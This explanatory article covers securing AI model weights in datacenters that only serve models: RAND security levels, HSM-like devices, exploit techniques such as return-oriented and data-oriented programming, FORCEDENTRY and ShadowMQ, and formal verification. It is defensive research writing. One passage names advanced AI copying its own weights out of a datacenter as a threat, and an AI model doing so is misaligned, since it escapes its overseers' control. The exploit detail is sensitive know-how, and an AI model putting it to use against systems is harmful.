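# Securing AI model weights in a datacenter that can only serve a model

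## What a serving-only datacenter is and what it should prevent

A serving-only datacenter is a facility whose machines answer requests to an AI model and run no other program. Its purpose is to make the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, harder to steal. An AI company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights to itself and sends customers only the answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the datacenters behind frontier models, the most capable of their time, as an unprecedented concentration of value, and predicts that capable states and sophisticated insiders will target them.

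The machines in ordinary AI datacenters are general-purpose computers, so they will run any program that someone with enough access supplies, including one that copies the weights. A serving-only design is meant to prevent them from running arbitrary programs.

### Weights, tokens and inference

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them. To answer a request, the serving software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). Accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, then run the tokens through many layers of multiplications with the weights to produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process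 is called inference, or serving.

The accelerators need the weights in usable form for every token they produce, so encrypting the file on disk protects the weights only until the model starts running. After that, a program with sufficient access to the accelerators' memory can read the weights, which is why controlling which programs the machine can run matters so much.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the model's layers, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

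The size of a model's weights offers only limited protection against theft. Frontier models took up terabytes in 2024, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with each weight rounded to four bits. At that precision, a model with a trillion weights fits into 500 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer in under seven minutes.

A thief who copies the weights once can run the model without any of the company's safeguards. A company can limit how much a customer uses, screen prompts, block answers, close accounts and withdraw a model, but these controls run on its own computers and aren't part of the weights file. Safety training is stored in the weights, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI systems from states, pointed out that thieves can remove the safety fine-tuning from a stolen model. The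 owner also can't revoke a stolen copy the way it could change a leaked password. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They used those interviews and the public record to build a scale of attackers, called operational capacity (OC) classes, and a matching scale of security levels (SL).

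| Attackers | Rough resources for one operation | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with real access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
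| OC5: those powers' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The study also lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribery and a military takeover of the building. For each vector, the experts estimated the chance that a single attempt would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. For bribing an insider, for example, they estimated at most 20% for amateurs, 60–80% for a crime syndicate and more than 80% for a top-priority state operation.

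RAND stresses that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. Restricting code is therefore not enough on its own, because "running unauthorized code" is only one of the nine categories. But the restriction also helps somewhat against other categories. A stolen administrator password or a bribed operator is much less useful to an attacker if the administrator's account has no way to copy the weights.

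The levels are based on expert judgment rather than measurement, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility built from proven technologies. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

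### A machine with no command that reads the weights out

The basic proposal is a machine that accepts prompts, returns tokens and has no command for reading out the weights. RAND's benchmarks approach this design in stages. At SL3, even authorized staff may access the weights only through restricted interfaces. The interface RAND suggests for serving customers accepts text and returns only tokens or their scores. An interface with no "copy" command can still leak the weights. If it has a function that returns a single weight by its position in the file, someone can call that function repeatedly until they have the whole model.

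At SL4, every connection between the protected machines and the outside world must pass through simple, specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. For SL5, RAND recommends developing something new, modeled on the hardware security module.

*Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry by the US standards institute NIST, defines an HSM as a physical device that safeguards cryptographic keys and does cryptographic processing with them. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, use HSMs for their most sensitive keys. A computer sends the module data to sign, and the module calculates the signature internally and returns only that. In a strict configuration, no command exports the key, so even the module's administrators can use it without seeing it.

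RAND proposes a roughly similar device, with the weights in place of the key and the model's answer in place of the signature. It would support only inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The hardware itself would enforce those limits, so the device would not rely only on a check that its software is validly signed. A tamperproof enclosure would guard against physical attack. RAND argued that this would shrink the attack surface (the points where an attacker can reach the system) far more than its other proposals. In 2024, it knew of no existing implementation.

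The comparison with an HSM is imperfect. A key is at most a few thousand bits long, and the signing procedure is a published standard that may stay the same for a decade. A frontier model fills the memory of many accelerators, which have to exchange data constantly, and engineers keep changing both the model and the program that runs it. RAND left open how much flexibility the devices should allow and whether one device could copy its weights to another when demand rises. A language model's answers also leak some information about its weights, whereas cryptographers design signatures to reveal nothing useful about the key.

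### Three readings of "serving-only"

People who say that a machine can only serve a model may mean quite different things:

- (a) No outsider can submit programs to the machine.
- (b) No program outside a fixed, approved set can start on the machine, whoever tries to start it.
- (c) The hardware cannot compute anything but the model.

An ordinary server might be a Linux computer with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs' memory holds the weights, and a serving program, written largely in Python, waits for requests.

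This server meets (a) almost by default. Customers send text, which the serving program handles as data, and they have no way to upload a program. This arrangement is common, but a careless feature can undo it. RAND cites MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code. An attacker prompted the model to generate code of the attacker's choosing, and so gained access to the application's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. AI products now routinely run code written by models, so a provider that wants to keep meeting (a) has to run that code on machines that don't hold the weights.

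Even when (a) holds, it does not limit insiders. An engineer with the administrator password can log in to the server and copy the weights. An intruder who finds a serious bug in the serving program may be able to do the same.

To get the same server to (b), each stage of the startup sequence has to verify the next, from the firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) up to the operating system. The operating system has to block every program that isn't on the list, and remote login, command shells and debugging tools have to be removed. Python's interpreter will run any script, so approving it amounts to approving everything unless the list also restricts it to specific scripts. RAND asks for strict lists of approved applications at SL4, but doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the necessary review, since they depend on so many other pieces of software.

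Attestation is another way to get close to (b). The hardware issues a signed statement about which software it has loaded, and a key server releases decryption keys only if the statement matches the approved version. Anthropic describes using attestation to control which software may use the keys, and a paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic applies the same approach to both user data and model weights. An unapproved program can still start, but it has only encrypted data and no key. This protects against theft about as well as blocking the program would, provided that the approved software has no bug that lets an attacker take it over.

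Changing the server's settings cannot bring it to (c), because its GPUs and central processor are programmable by design. The owner would have to replace them. One extreme option is a chip with the weights built into its metal. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that such a chip would be extremely restrictive and would need its own manufacturing process, while the architecture of frontier models keeps changing. Hardware that meets (c) for a whole model is therefore rare. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for something like it only at the boundary, in the small devices that pass requests in and answers out. A facility could have fixed-function hardware at the boundary and, inside, ordinary accelerators with a fixed set of programs, which looks much more practical.

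A company that describes its machines as "locked down" may mean only that customers cannot run code on them. That description could be true even if the whole operations team can still run code there.

### The other programs in the building

The main obstacle to (b) and (c) is that the hardware used to serve a model runs other code besides the serving program. Network cards have their own processors and firmware, and network switches run operating systems. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators control the machine remotely, even when it is off. Drives and power supplies have firmware too. Any of this code may belong to the trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. RAND wants auditors to examine the source code behind all hardware at SL4, and in 2024 it called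 network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap.

Updates pose a harder problem, because an update system exists to put new programs on machines. An attacker who gains control of it can replace the approved programs, but without it operators can't fix bugs discovered later. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* notes that many security-critical components, such as networking equipment, are under active development, and that adopting new hardware will require changes to security-critical code. A "fixed" set of programs may therefore need regular revision.

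Thiergart generally advises cutting complexity radically, because attackers can target every added part. But in 2025 she listed whether inference could continue at SL5 at all as an open question.

### What the restriction would and wouldn't prevent

The restriction is meant to prevent theft of the weights, whether by an intruder who has broken into the network, an employee who has taken a bribe, or the model itself. Thiergart argues that security teams should treat advanced AI systems as a new kind of insider, one that might try to copy its own weights out of the datacenter.

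A serving-only datacenter protects only the copy of the weights inside it. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a company has to guard a model: training, research, internal use, public access and installation at a customer's site. Researchers often need far more freedom than a serving-only machine allows, and a thief will prefer whichever copy is easiest to reach. Training methods and other algorithmic secrets are a separate problem. They can be as short as a few lines of code, and an employee may leave with them memorized. RAND has since written a framework for protecting them, which covers 44 attack vectors.

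Misuse through the normal interface also remains possible. An attacker who takes over a computer connected to an HSM cannot extract the key, but may still be able to get fraudulent documents signed with it. Similarly, a customer can talk a model into helping with a crime without access to the weights. RAND says its HSM-like device would not prevent the abuse of legitimate access.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens from American frontier models since 2024. Distillation works through questions and answers, which a serving-only datacenter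 is built to carry, so providers would still need account checks, filters and monitoring to deal with it. These additional programs would also have to run somewhere.

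## Why a machine with a fixed program can still be made to compute something else

Keeping unapproved programs off a machine, which is reading (b) above, does not determine what the machine will compute. Researchers and spyware makers have repeatedly gotten machines that accepted only approved code to perform calculations that the code's developers never intended. Each attack required a flaw in the approved code.

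### Barriers against foreign code

A computer stores programs and data in the same memory, both as numbers. In the classic attack, a program sets aside room for, say, 100 characters of input and doesn't check how many arrive. A longer input spills into neighboring memory and may overwrite the return address, the location where the processor continues after the current function finishes. If the attacker has put machine code in the input and the new address points to that code, the processor runs it. Shmatikov, in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes such code as "masquerading as data".

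Engineers usually rely on three barriers against this:

- Write-or-execute memory, often written W⊕X, makes each stretch of memory either writable or executable, never both. Input has to land in writable memory, so the processor refuses to run it.
- With signed code, the operating system checks a digital signature before it loads a program and rejects anything the owner hasn't signed.
- Unchangeable program memory, such as a chip that the manufacturer fills once, leaves an intruder no way to alter the program at all.

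These barriers can also break legitimate software that generates new code while it runs. Shmatikov mentions that non-executable data breaks ActionScript, the language of Flash animations.

All three barriers restrict where instructions come from, but not the order in which the processor runs the permitted instructions or the data it runs them on.

### Code reuse

An older way around write-or-execute memory was to redirect a program into a function it already contained. Attackers favored functions from libc, the standard C library, which includes one for starting other programs. The obvious fix was to remove the dangerous functions from the library.

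Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that the fix doesn't work, because an attacker needs no functions at all. Ordinary code contains many short runs of instructions that end in a "return". One might load a number, another add two numbers, and another store the result. Shacham called these runs gadgets. Each "return" makes the processor fetch its next address from the stack, a region of writable memory, so an attacker who controls the stack can write a list of gadget addresses there that acts as a program. With enough gadgets, such a program can carry out any computation.

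Most servers use x86 processors, which make this easier because their instructions vary in length and nothing in memory marks where one begins. A processor that starts reading in the middle of an instruction will find a different one that neither the programmer nor the compiler intended. Someone who removes risky instructions by reading the program's source code won't see these. The problem isn't limited to x86. *Return-Oriented Programming*, a fuller account of the technique by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, treats it as a general threat that defeats the write-or-execute protections from Microsoft, Intel and AMD.

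Attestation doesn't detect code reuse, because the attacked machine has loaded exactly the approved software. A key server that relies on attestation alone will keep releasing keys to it.

Later defenses made such attacks harder. Operating systems now shuffle the positions of code in memory (address space layout randomization, or ASLR), so that an attacker doesn't know which addresses to list. But *Eternal War in Memory* (2014), a survey of these defenses, found that several kinds of attack, including code reuse, still worked against every protection then in wide use. A stricter defense, control-flow integrity, checks that each jump goes to a destination the program was written to allow, but it doesn't check data.

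### Attacks that change only data

*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) examines how much an attacker can compute while a program follows only its normal paths. Suppose a server handles requests in a loop, and each pass adds two variables and copies a block of memory. If a flaw lets the attacker overwrite the variables these steps use, the attacker can choose what the server adds and copies on every pass. Over many passes, the attacker can combine these steps into a different calculation, even though the server still runs the programmers' instructions in their intended order.

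This works in ordinary software. Hu and colleagues examined nine real programs and found that eight contained the gadgets needed to simulate arbitrary computation. They confirmed that an attacker could build any computation in two of those eight. They also built three complete attacks, all with write-or-execute memory and address shuffling switched on. One got past the shuffling without learning any addresses, and another turned the program into a bot that took commands over the network.

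The remaining attack changed the memory permissions. If a running program can make memory executable, an attacker who subverts that program can bypass write-or-execute protection. The designer of a serving-only machine can avoid this by setting the permissions at startup and then removing the ability to change them.

Monitoring may catch some of these attacks. *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, by Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues, points out that they can disturb a program's behavior in visible ways, for instance by making it repeat a loop unusually often or take combinations of branches that don't belong together. The paper still lists a deployable defense as an open challenge.

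### Weird machines

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), the security researcher Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, explains in general terms what these attacks have in common. He begins with the machine that the programmer has in mind, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A program makes a general-purpose processor imitate this intended machine.

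The processor has far more states than the intended machine needs. Suppose an electronic lock can be locked, unlocked or in alarm, and its program records these conditions as 0, 1 and 2 in one byte of memory. A byte can hold 256 values, so 253 of them have no meaning. In a real program, with millions of bytes, nearly all possible states are meaningless. Some are harmless, because the processor passes through them while moving from one intended state to the next. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

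A flaw or a hardware fault can put the processor into a weird state, one that the program's rules weren't written for. The processor keeps applying those rules anyway, and each new piece of input moves it to another state. The attacker's inputs thus act as instructions for a second computer inside the first, called a weird machine. Dullien defines exploiting a program as setting up a weird machine, starting it and programming it so that it breaks a security property of the intended machine.

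Whether a program is exploitable therefore depends on the security property it must preserve and on what the attacker can do. Dullien illustrates this with a small program that stores secrets under passwords and should release a secret only to someone who gives the right password. The attacker may flip one bit of memory, once. Dullien analyzes two versions of the program that behave identically in normal use. The first is exploitable because each record contains the memory address of the next, and a flipped bit can make the program treat the attacker's data as such an address. The second keeps its records in a plain table with no addresses, and Dullien proves that the same attacker can do hardly any better than guess passwords. A program can thus remain secure despite some memory corruption if its designer ensures that the resulting weird states are of little use to the attacker.

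A weird machine can steal model weights without being as powerful as those in Shacham's and Hu's papers, because it only has to read memory and send it out. A serving program already needs access to the weights and a connection to customers to do its job. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let attackers read a server's memory without having to compute anything. A widely used encryption library didn't check the length that a visitor claimed for a short message, and replied with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in memory, sometimes including private keys.

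### The AVC Advantage voting machine

The Sequoia AVC Advantage is an American electronic voting machine designed in the early 1980s. On paper, it is close to an ideal fixed-program computer. All its software is in read-only memory, and the hardware blocks the execution of any instruction from working memory (RAM), so an attacker who loads a program into RAM can't run it.

Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, nevertheless took control of the Sequoia machine, a direct-recording electronic (DRE) voting machine. They had no source code and no documentation beyond what Sequoia had published on its website, so they first recovered the program from the machine's chips and worked out what it did. They found that the software mishandled the contents of a memory cartridge, a removable part that election officials plug into the machine. A cartridge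 with specially formatted contents could overwrite the stack. They then adapted Shacham's technique to the machine's Z80 processor and assembled a vote-stealing program from pieces of Sequoia's own code.

The demonstration worked on the real hardware. Checkoway and colleagues could make the machine misbehave in arbitrary ways, including changing the outcome of an election, without changing the read-only chips. An inspector who compared the chips' contents with the certified software would have found no difference.

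The attack requires physical access to the cartridge slot, and it took skilled people a lot of work. The machine's barrier held against the attack its designers knew about, but they had no way to plan for return-oriented programming, which nobody published until about 25 years later. A datacenter may not have to last for decades, but its owner faces a similar problem because the most capable states won't publish their methods in advance.

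### FORCEDENTRY

In 2021, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone infected with Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) traced the infection to a previously unknown attack on Apple's image-rendering library. The attack arrived through iMessage and didn't require the victim to tap anything.

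iPhones only run code with a valid signature, and they have write-or-execute memory as well. Beer and Groß (2021), who analyzed a sample for Google's Project Zero security team, explain how the attackers managed without new code. The message contained what looked like a GIF. Apple's software decided how to decode images by looking at their content and ignored the file name, so it recognized a PDF and passed it to the PDF decoder. Inside was an image in JBIG2, a format from the 1990s for compressing scanned pages.

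JBIG2 saves space by storing one picture of each letter and reusing it wherever the letter recurs. A file can correct small differences by having the decoder combine one patch of black and white pixels with another, using logical operations such as AND, OR and XOR. The format has no scripting language, loops, variables or conditions. In a correct decoder, these operations affect only the picture.

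Apple's decoder added up sizes in a variable that was too small for large totals, so it could reserve too little memory. The attackers used the resulting overflow to corrupt its record of where the picture ended, which let its pixel operations work on other parts of memory too. Each operation could then act as a logic gate, the element from which engineers build processors, on bits that the attackers chose. The file used more than 70,000 of these operations to build a small computer with registers and a circuit for adding 64-bit numbers. This computer searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic for the next stage of the attack, which broke out of the restricted environment around the decoder.

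Beer and Groß rated it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. AppleInsider's *NSO Group's exploits rival those of nation-states, security researchers say* reports that Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021 with iOS 14.8. Apple then reduced the number of image formats that a message could reach, so attackers lost access to many other decoders as well as the faulty one.

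The logic gates depended entirely on the overflow. A correct decoder would have turned the same 70,000 commands into an odd picture. Such a flaw can be very small. BLASTPASS, a later NSO attack on an image decoder, this time for the WebP format, began with a single four-byte value written 88 bytes past the end of a table. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) reports that the attackers used the corrupted memory to take control of the phone in a different way, and that the analyst's hunch that they had built another computer out of image operations was completely wrong.

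### Permitted commands in an unexpected order

Hardware security modules (HSMs), which RAND uses as the model for a weight-protecting device, have failed before, sometimes without any memory error. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) describes a family of attacks in which someone sends a security module only valid commands, but in a sequence its designers hadn't considered.

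One target was a module that banks used to protect the PINs of cash cards. To load a master key without letting any one employee know it, a bank split the key into two parts and gave them to different people. The module combined the parts with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. But it didn't check that the parts were different, so anyone could set a known master key of all zeros by entering the same part twice. Another permitted command exported working keys, encrypted under a master key of the user's choice. Although each command was reasonable alone, together they let a single employee steal the keys that protected customers' PINs.

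An attacker can sometimes use a device's copying function to extract its secrets. In *Unwrapping the Chrysalis*, Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch (2004) took apart the Luna CA3, a small security device for storing private keys. Its cloning protocol let an owner copy keys from one device to another without exposing them on the way. The researchers worked out the device's internal commands and used them to impersonate a second device. The CA3 then sent them its private keys, which they could read unencrypted.

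This bears on RAND's open question of whether one weight-protecting device may copy its weights to another when demand rises. A cloning command would be convenient for the operator, but its purpose would be to send the whole model out of the device. The safest design omits the command and loads each device separately from a protected source. If the command is necessary, its check on the receiving device matters as much as any other part of the design.

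### What a fixed program is worth

Each of these attacks depended on a mistake in a parser (code that breaks input into parts), in memory handling, or in the choice of commands. They would have failed against a fixed program without such mistakes. Restricting a machine to approved programs therefore protects the weights roughly to the extent that those programs are correct.

The restriction still helps, because even an intruder with a stolen password has to find and exploit a flaw. It also makes removing code worthwhile, since nobody can put it back. A weird machine has only the powers of the program in which it arises. If the component that reads customers' requests can't access the weights, a flaw there gives an attacker much less than the same flaw in a component that can. So it makes sense to split the software into parts that each have few powers, and to spend the most effort on the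 parts that handle both outside input and secrets.

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is one approach to securing a program's input handling. *What are Weird Machines?*, a page at Dartmouth College, describes it as an effort to eliminate whole classes of input-related bugs and the weird machines that come with them. The programmer defines the valid inputs exactly, as a simple formal language, and has the program reject everything else before any other code processes it. A plain-text interface does well by this standard, but not if it also accepts images, PDFs and archives.

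A machine with fewer flaws may still have one, and one can be enough to make it compute something else. Flaws have also become easier to find. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, and concludes that the standard defenses are no longer sufficient.

### Proving the remaining code correct

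Testing checks a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a written specification on every input, usually with a computer checking each step of the proof. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the gold standard for high-assurance software.

The great advantage of formal proofs against weird machines is that the defender doesn't have to guess the attack. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* makes this argument for complex systems in general. For example, if engineers in the 1980s had proved that the voting machine's cartridge software never writes outside its own memory, that would have stopped the 2009 attack, even though the attack used return-oriented programming, which didn't exist when the machine was designed.

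The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel: the small core of an operating system that allocates memory and processor time and keeps programs apart. Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that its 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires, which rules out buffer overflows and similar memory errors in that code. Testing and ordinary use had found 16 defects before verification of the C code began, and verification found another 144. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program on some processors and showed that a suitably configured kernel prevents one program from reading or altering another's data without permission.

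There is also some evidence from attackers. A program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of professional hackers control of one compartment of its mission computer. They could crash their own compartment but not break out of it.

Several assumptions behind the seL4 proof matter in a datacenter. The 2009 proof assumes that the hardware works as documented and that the startup code, the cache handling and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct. It doesn't cover devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as accelerators and network cards constantly do, unless additional hardware confines them. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something about another program on the same machine from how long operations take.

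Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, reviews how an attacker might get around proof-carrying code, a scheme in which an untrusted program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain rules. The rules may forbid too little, the proof may describe memory or the processor wrongly, or the logical system itself may have a fault. Wherever the proof captures too little, there is room for a weird machine. The Spectre attacks, public since 2018, are a practical example of exploiting a wrong description of the processor. They take advantage of processors that guess which instructions come next and run them early, and so leak data from programs that are correct according to the processor's manual.

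For a long time, the more pressing objection was the amount of work a proof required. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools, and was about 200,000 lines long. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, so at that rate nobody would consider verifying it. A serving program that changes every few weeks would change faster than its proof could be updated.

RAND's *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (June 2026) examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks. RAND is also paying for a trial, *HighVoltage*, in which Galois and the company Math, Inc. will attempt an AI-assisted proof for about 1,200 lines of Linux code. WireGuard, a program for encrypted network connections, uses this code to set up a connection. The proof would have to show that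 the code follows the protocol and makes no memory errors. The code is a tiny part of the kernel, but people already use it, whereas the seL4 team wrote its kernel with the proof in mind.

AI changes how much work it takes to prove code correct, because nobody has to trust the AI. A proof checker, which is a comparatively small program, accepts or rejects each step, so a model can try thousands of wrong approaches without harm. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how this works for cryptographic code in production. One tool translates the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Libraries of formal definitions specify what the code should compute. Two AI provers then write the missing proofs, and Lean checks them. People still have to make sure that the translation is faithful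 and the specification is correct.

Anthropic's model Claude has done this on a much larger scale, proving security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian-language technology site. The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a program of 18,000 instructions takes around 600,000. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them, including one for an overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files.

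FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS depended on memory errors in code that reads complicated files, so this is the right kind of proof for that threat. It also covers the compiled instructions, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. But those instructions are for RISC-V processors, and most servers use x86 or Arm, for which someone would have to repeat the work. A specification made from a test also covers only the functions that the test calls. Having to repeat a proof is less of an obstacle than it used to be, though, if a model can do it in days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of checked proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. At that speed, an owner could plausibly require a new proof with every update to a small serving program.

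Proofs of memory safety would not have prevented the attack on the bank module that Bond and Anderson broke, because each command did exactly what it was supposed to do. Ruling out such attacks takes a proof about all possible sequences of commands, and someone must first specify what the module must never reveal. Claude did prove something stronger than memory safety for Linux's zlib code, which handles compressed data, by showing that the program matches its published specification. But a model server has no short, stable specification like zlib's to match.

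RAND's 2026 design for a secure inference datacenter deals with this by keeping the part that needs proof small. It uses fixed software, gives each component as few features as possible, and applies formal methods to the high-assurance components and the protocols that connect its separate zones. RAND accepts that fixed software is one reason the design won't suit most datacenters.

Even a small server needs an unusual specification, because the standard definition of confidentiality requires that a system's outputs not depend on the secret, and a model's outputs depend on its weights by design. The specification would have to state that requests can affect the machine only through the model's calculation, and that the server returns only the chosen tokens. A proof that the server meets this specification would rule out weird machines in the code it covers, as long as the hardware behaves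 as the proof assumes. It would not limit what the tokens themselves reveal about the weights.

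## The software that serves a model

A serving program small enough to prove correct would be quite different from those companies use today. vLLM and SGLang, two of the most popular, are open-source projects written largely in Python. NVIDIA makes TensorRT-LLM, which runs language models on its own GPUs, and Triton Inference Server, which serves many kinds of model. All four do far more than calculate tokens, and most of the serious flaws researchers reported in them in 2025 and 2026 were in code that a serving-only machine would not need.

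### The path of a request

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through vLLM's code as of August 2025. The request arrives over the web as JSON, a text format for structured data, and contains the prompt and settings such as the answer's maximum length. A web server parses it and can check the customer's access key.

If the prompt is a chat, the server then runs a template, a small program that joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote each. The template is written in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions, and usually comes with the model. The tokenizer then turns the prompt's text into a list of token numbers, which are positions in the vocabulary. Decoders unpack compressed image, audio and video files into arrays of numbers.

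Customers can also ask for answers in a fixed format, such as valid JSON. vLLM then gives the format's grammar to an outside library, which compiles it into a state machine that specifies which tokens may come next at each point in the answer.

If several copies of the model are running, the server picks the one with the lowest load, calculated as the number of running requests plus four times the number of waiting ones. The server then sends the request to that copy's engine, a separate process that controls the GPUs.

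The engine works in steps, and before each one a scheduler decides which requests take part. A new request needs prefill, a pass over its whole prompt, while a request already under way needs decoding, a pass over only its latest token. The scheduler gives priority to requests that are decoding.

Decoding takes little compute only because the engine keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for all earlier tokens. It stores them in the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens. Gordic's formula for the size of a block in one layer is 2 × 16 × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number. A model with eight key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers therefore needs 65,536 bytes per block in each layer. With 80 layers, that comes to about 330 kilobytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. If two prompts begin with the same text, the engine can reuse the blocks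 for that text.

The GPUs run the tokens through the model's layers using kernels, which are small programs for accelerators. When vLLM starts, it can compile the model into kernels for the particular GPU. It also normally records the sequence of GPU operations for several batch sizes to replay later.

The sampler converts the token scores z from each pass into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T) and draws a token from them. The temperature T controls how random the choice is. If the request includes a grammar, the sampler first sets the scores of tokens the grammar forbids to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

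Many engines use speculative decoding to generate text faster. A fast procedure proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the large model assigns a proposed token probability p and the fast procedure assigned it q. The engine always accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q) and discards the remaining proposals. The answers have the same distribution as they would without speculative decoding, so a serving-only build could omit it and lose only speed.

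Finally, the server turns the tokens back into text, checks whether the answer has ended, and sends it as JSON with the reason for stopping and the number of tokens used. If the output includes a tool call, such as a web search, a parser extracts the tool's name and arguments. While processing the request, the server records it in logs and statistics.

| Step | Kind of logic | Code generated or loaded while running |
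|---|---|---|
| Web parsing and access keys | Configurable | None necessary |
| Chat template | Configurable | A Jinja program from the model or the request |
| Tokenizing | Fixed, given a vocabulary | None |
| Decoding images, audio and video | Different for every file format | Sometimes an outside program |
| Output grammar | Configurable | A state machine compiled for the request |
| Messages between processes | Fixed layout possible | Serialized Python objects in some systems |
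| Scheduling and cache management | Configurable | None |
| Prefill and decoding | Fixed | Kernels compiled and recorded at startup |
| Sampling | Fixed, with numeric settings | None, unless customers may supply code |
| Output formatting and tool parsing | Configurable | None necessary |
| Logging | Configurable | None |

A company could produce most of this code in advance. A build machine without the weights can compile the kernels and finalize the template, and the approved software can include the results. Grammars are the main exception, because customers keep writing new ones.

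### ShadowMQ

By late October 2026, vuln.today's *Vllm*, a page that collects public vulnerability reports, listed 113 of them for vLLM. Most of the recent ones describe flaws that only let an attacker crash the server. The most serious flaws let an attacker run code on it, and many of these had the same cause in both vLLM and competing software.

The parts of a serving system send each other Python objects, such as requests and arrays. Serialization turns these objects into bytes, and Python's most convenient tool for this is a module called pickle. A pickled object can specify functions for the receiver to call while rebuilding it. Anyone who can send a pickled object to a program that will rebuild it can therefore run code on the machine running that program.

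In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled whatever arrived at a network socket, without checking who had sent it. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library that all these projects used. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers.

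The repairs differed in how much they fixed. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to msgpack, a compact binary format. Data in either format can't make the receiver call a function. vLLM made a newer engine the default in place of the vulnerable one. NVIDIA made TensorRT-LLM check that the sender holds a secret key, which blocks senders without the key but presumably not an attacker who controls a machine that has it.

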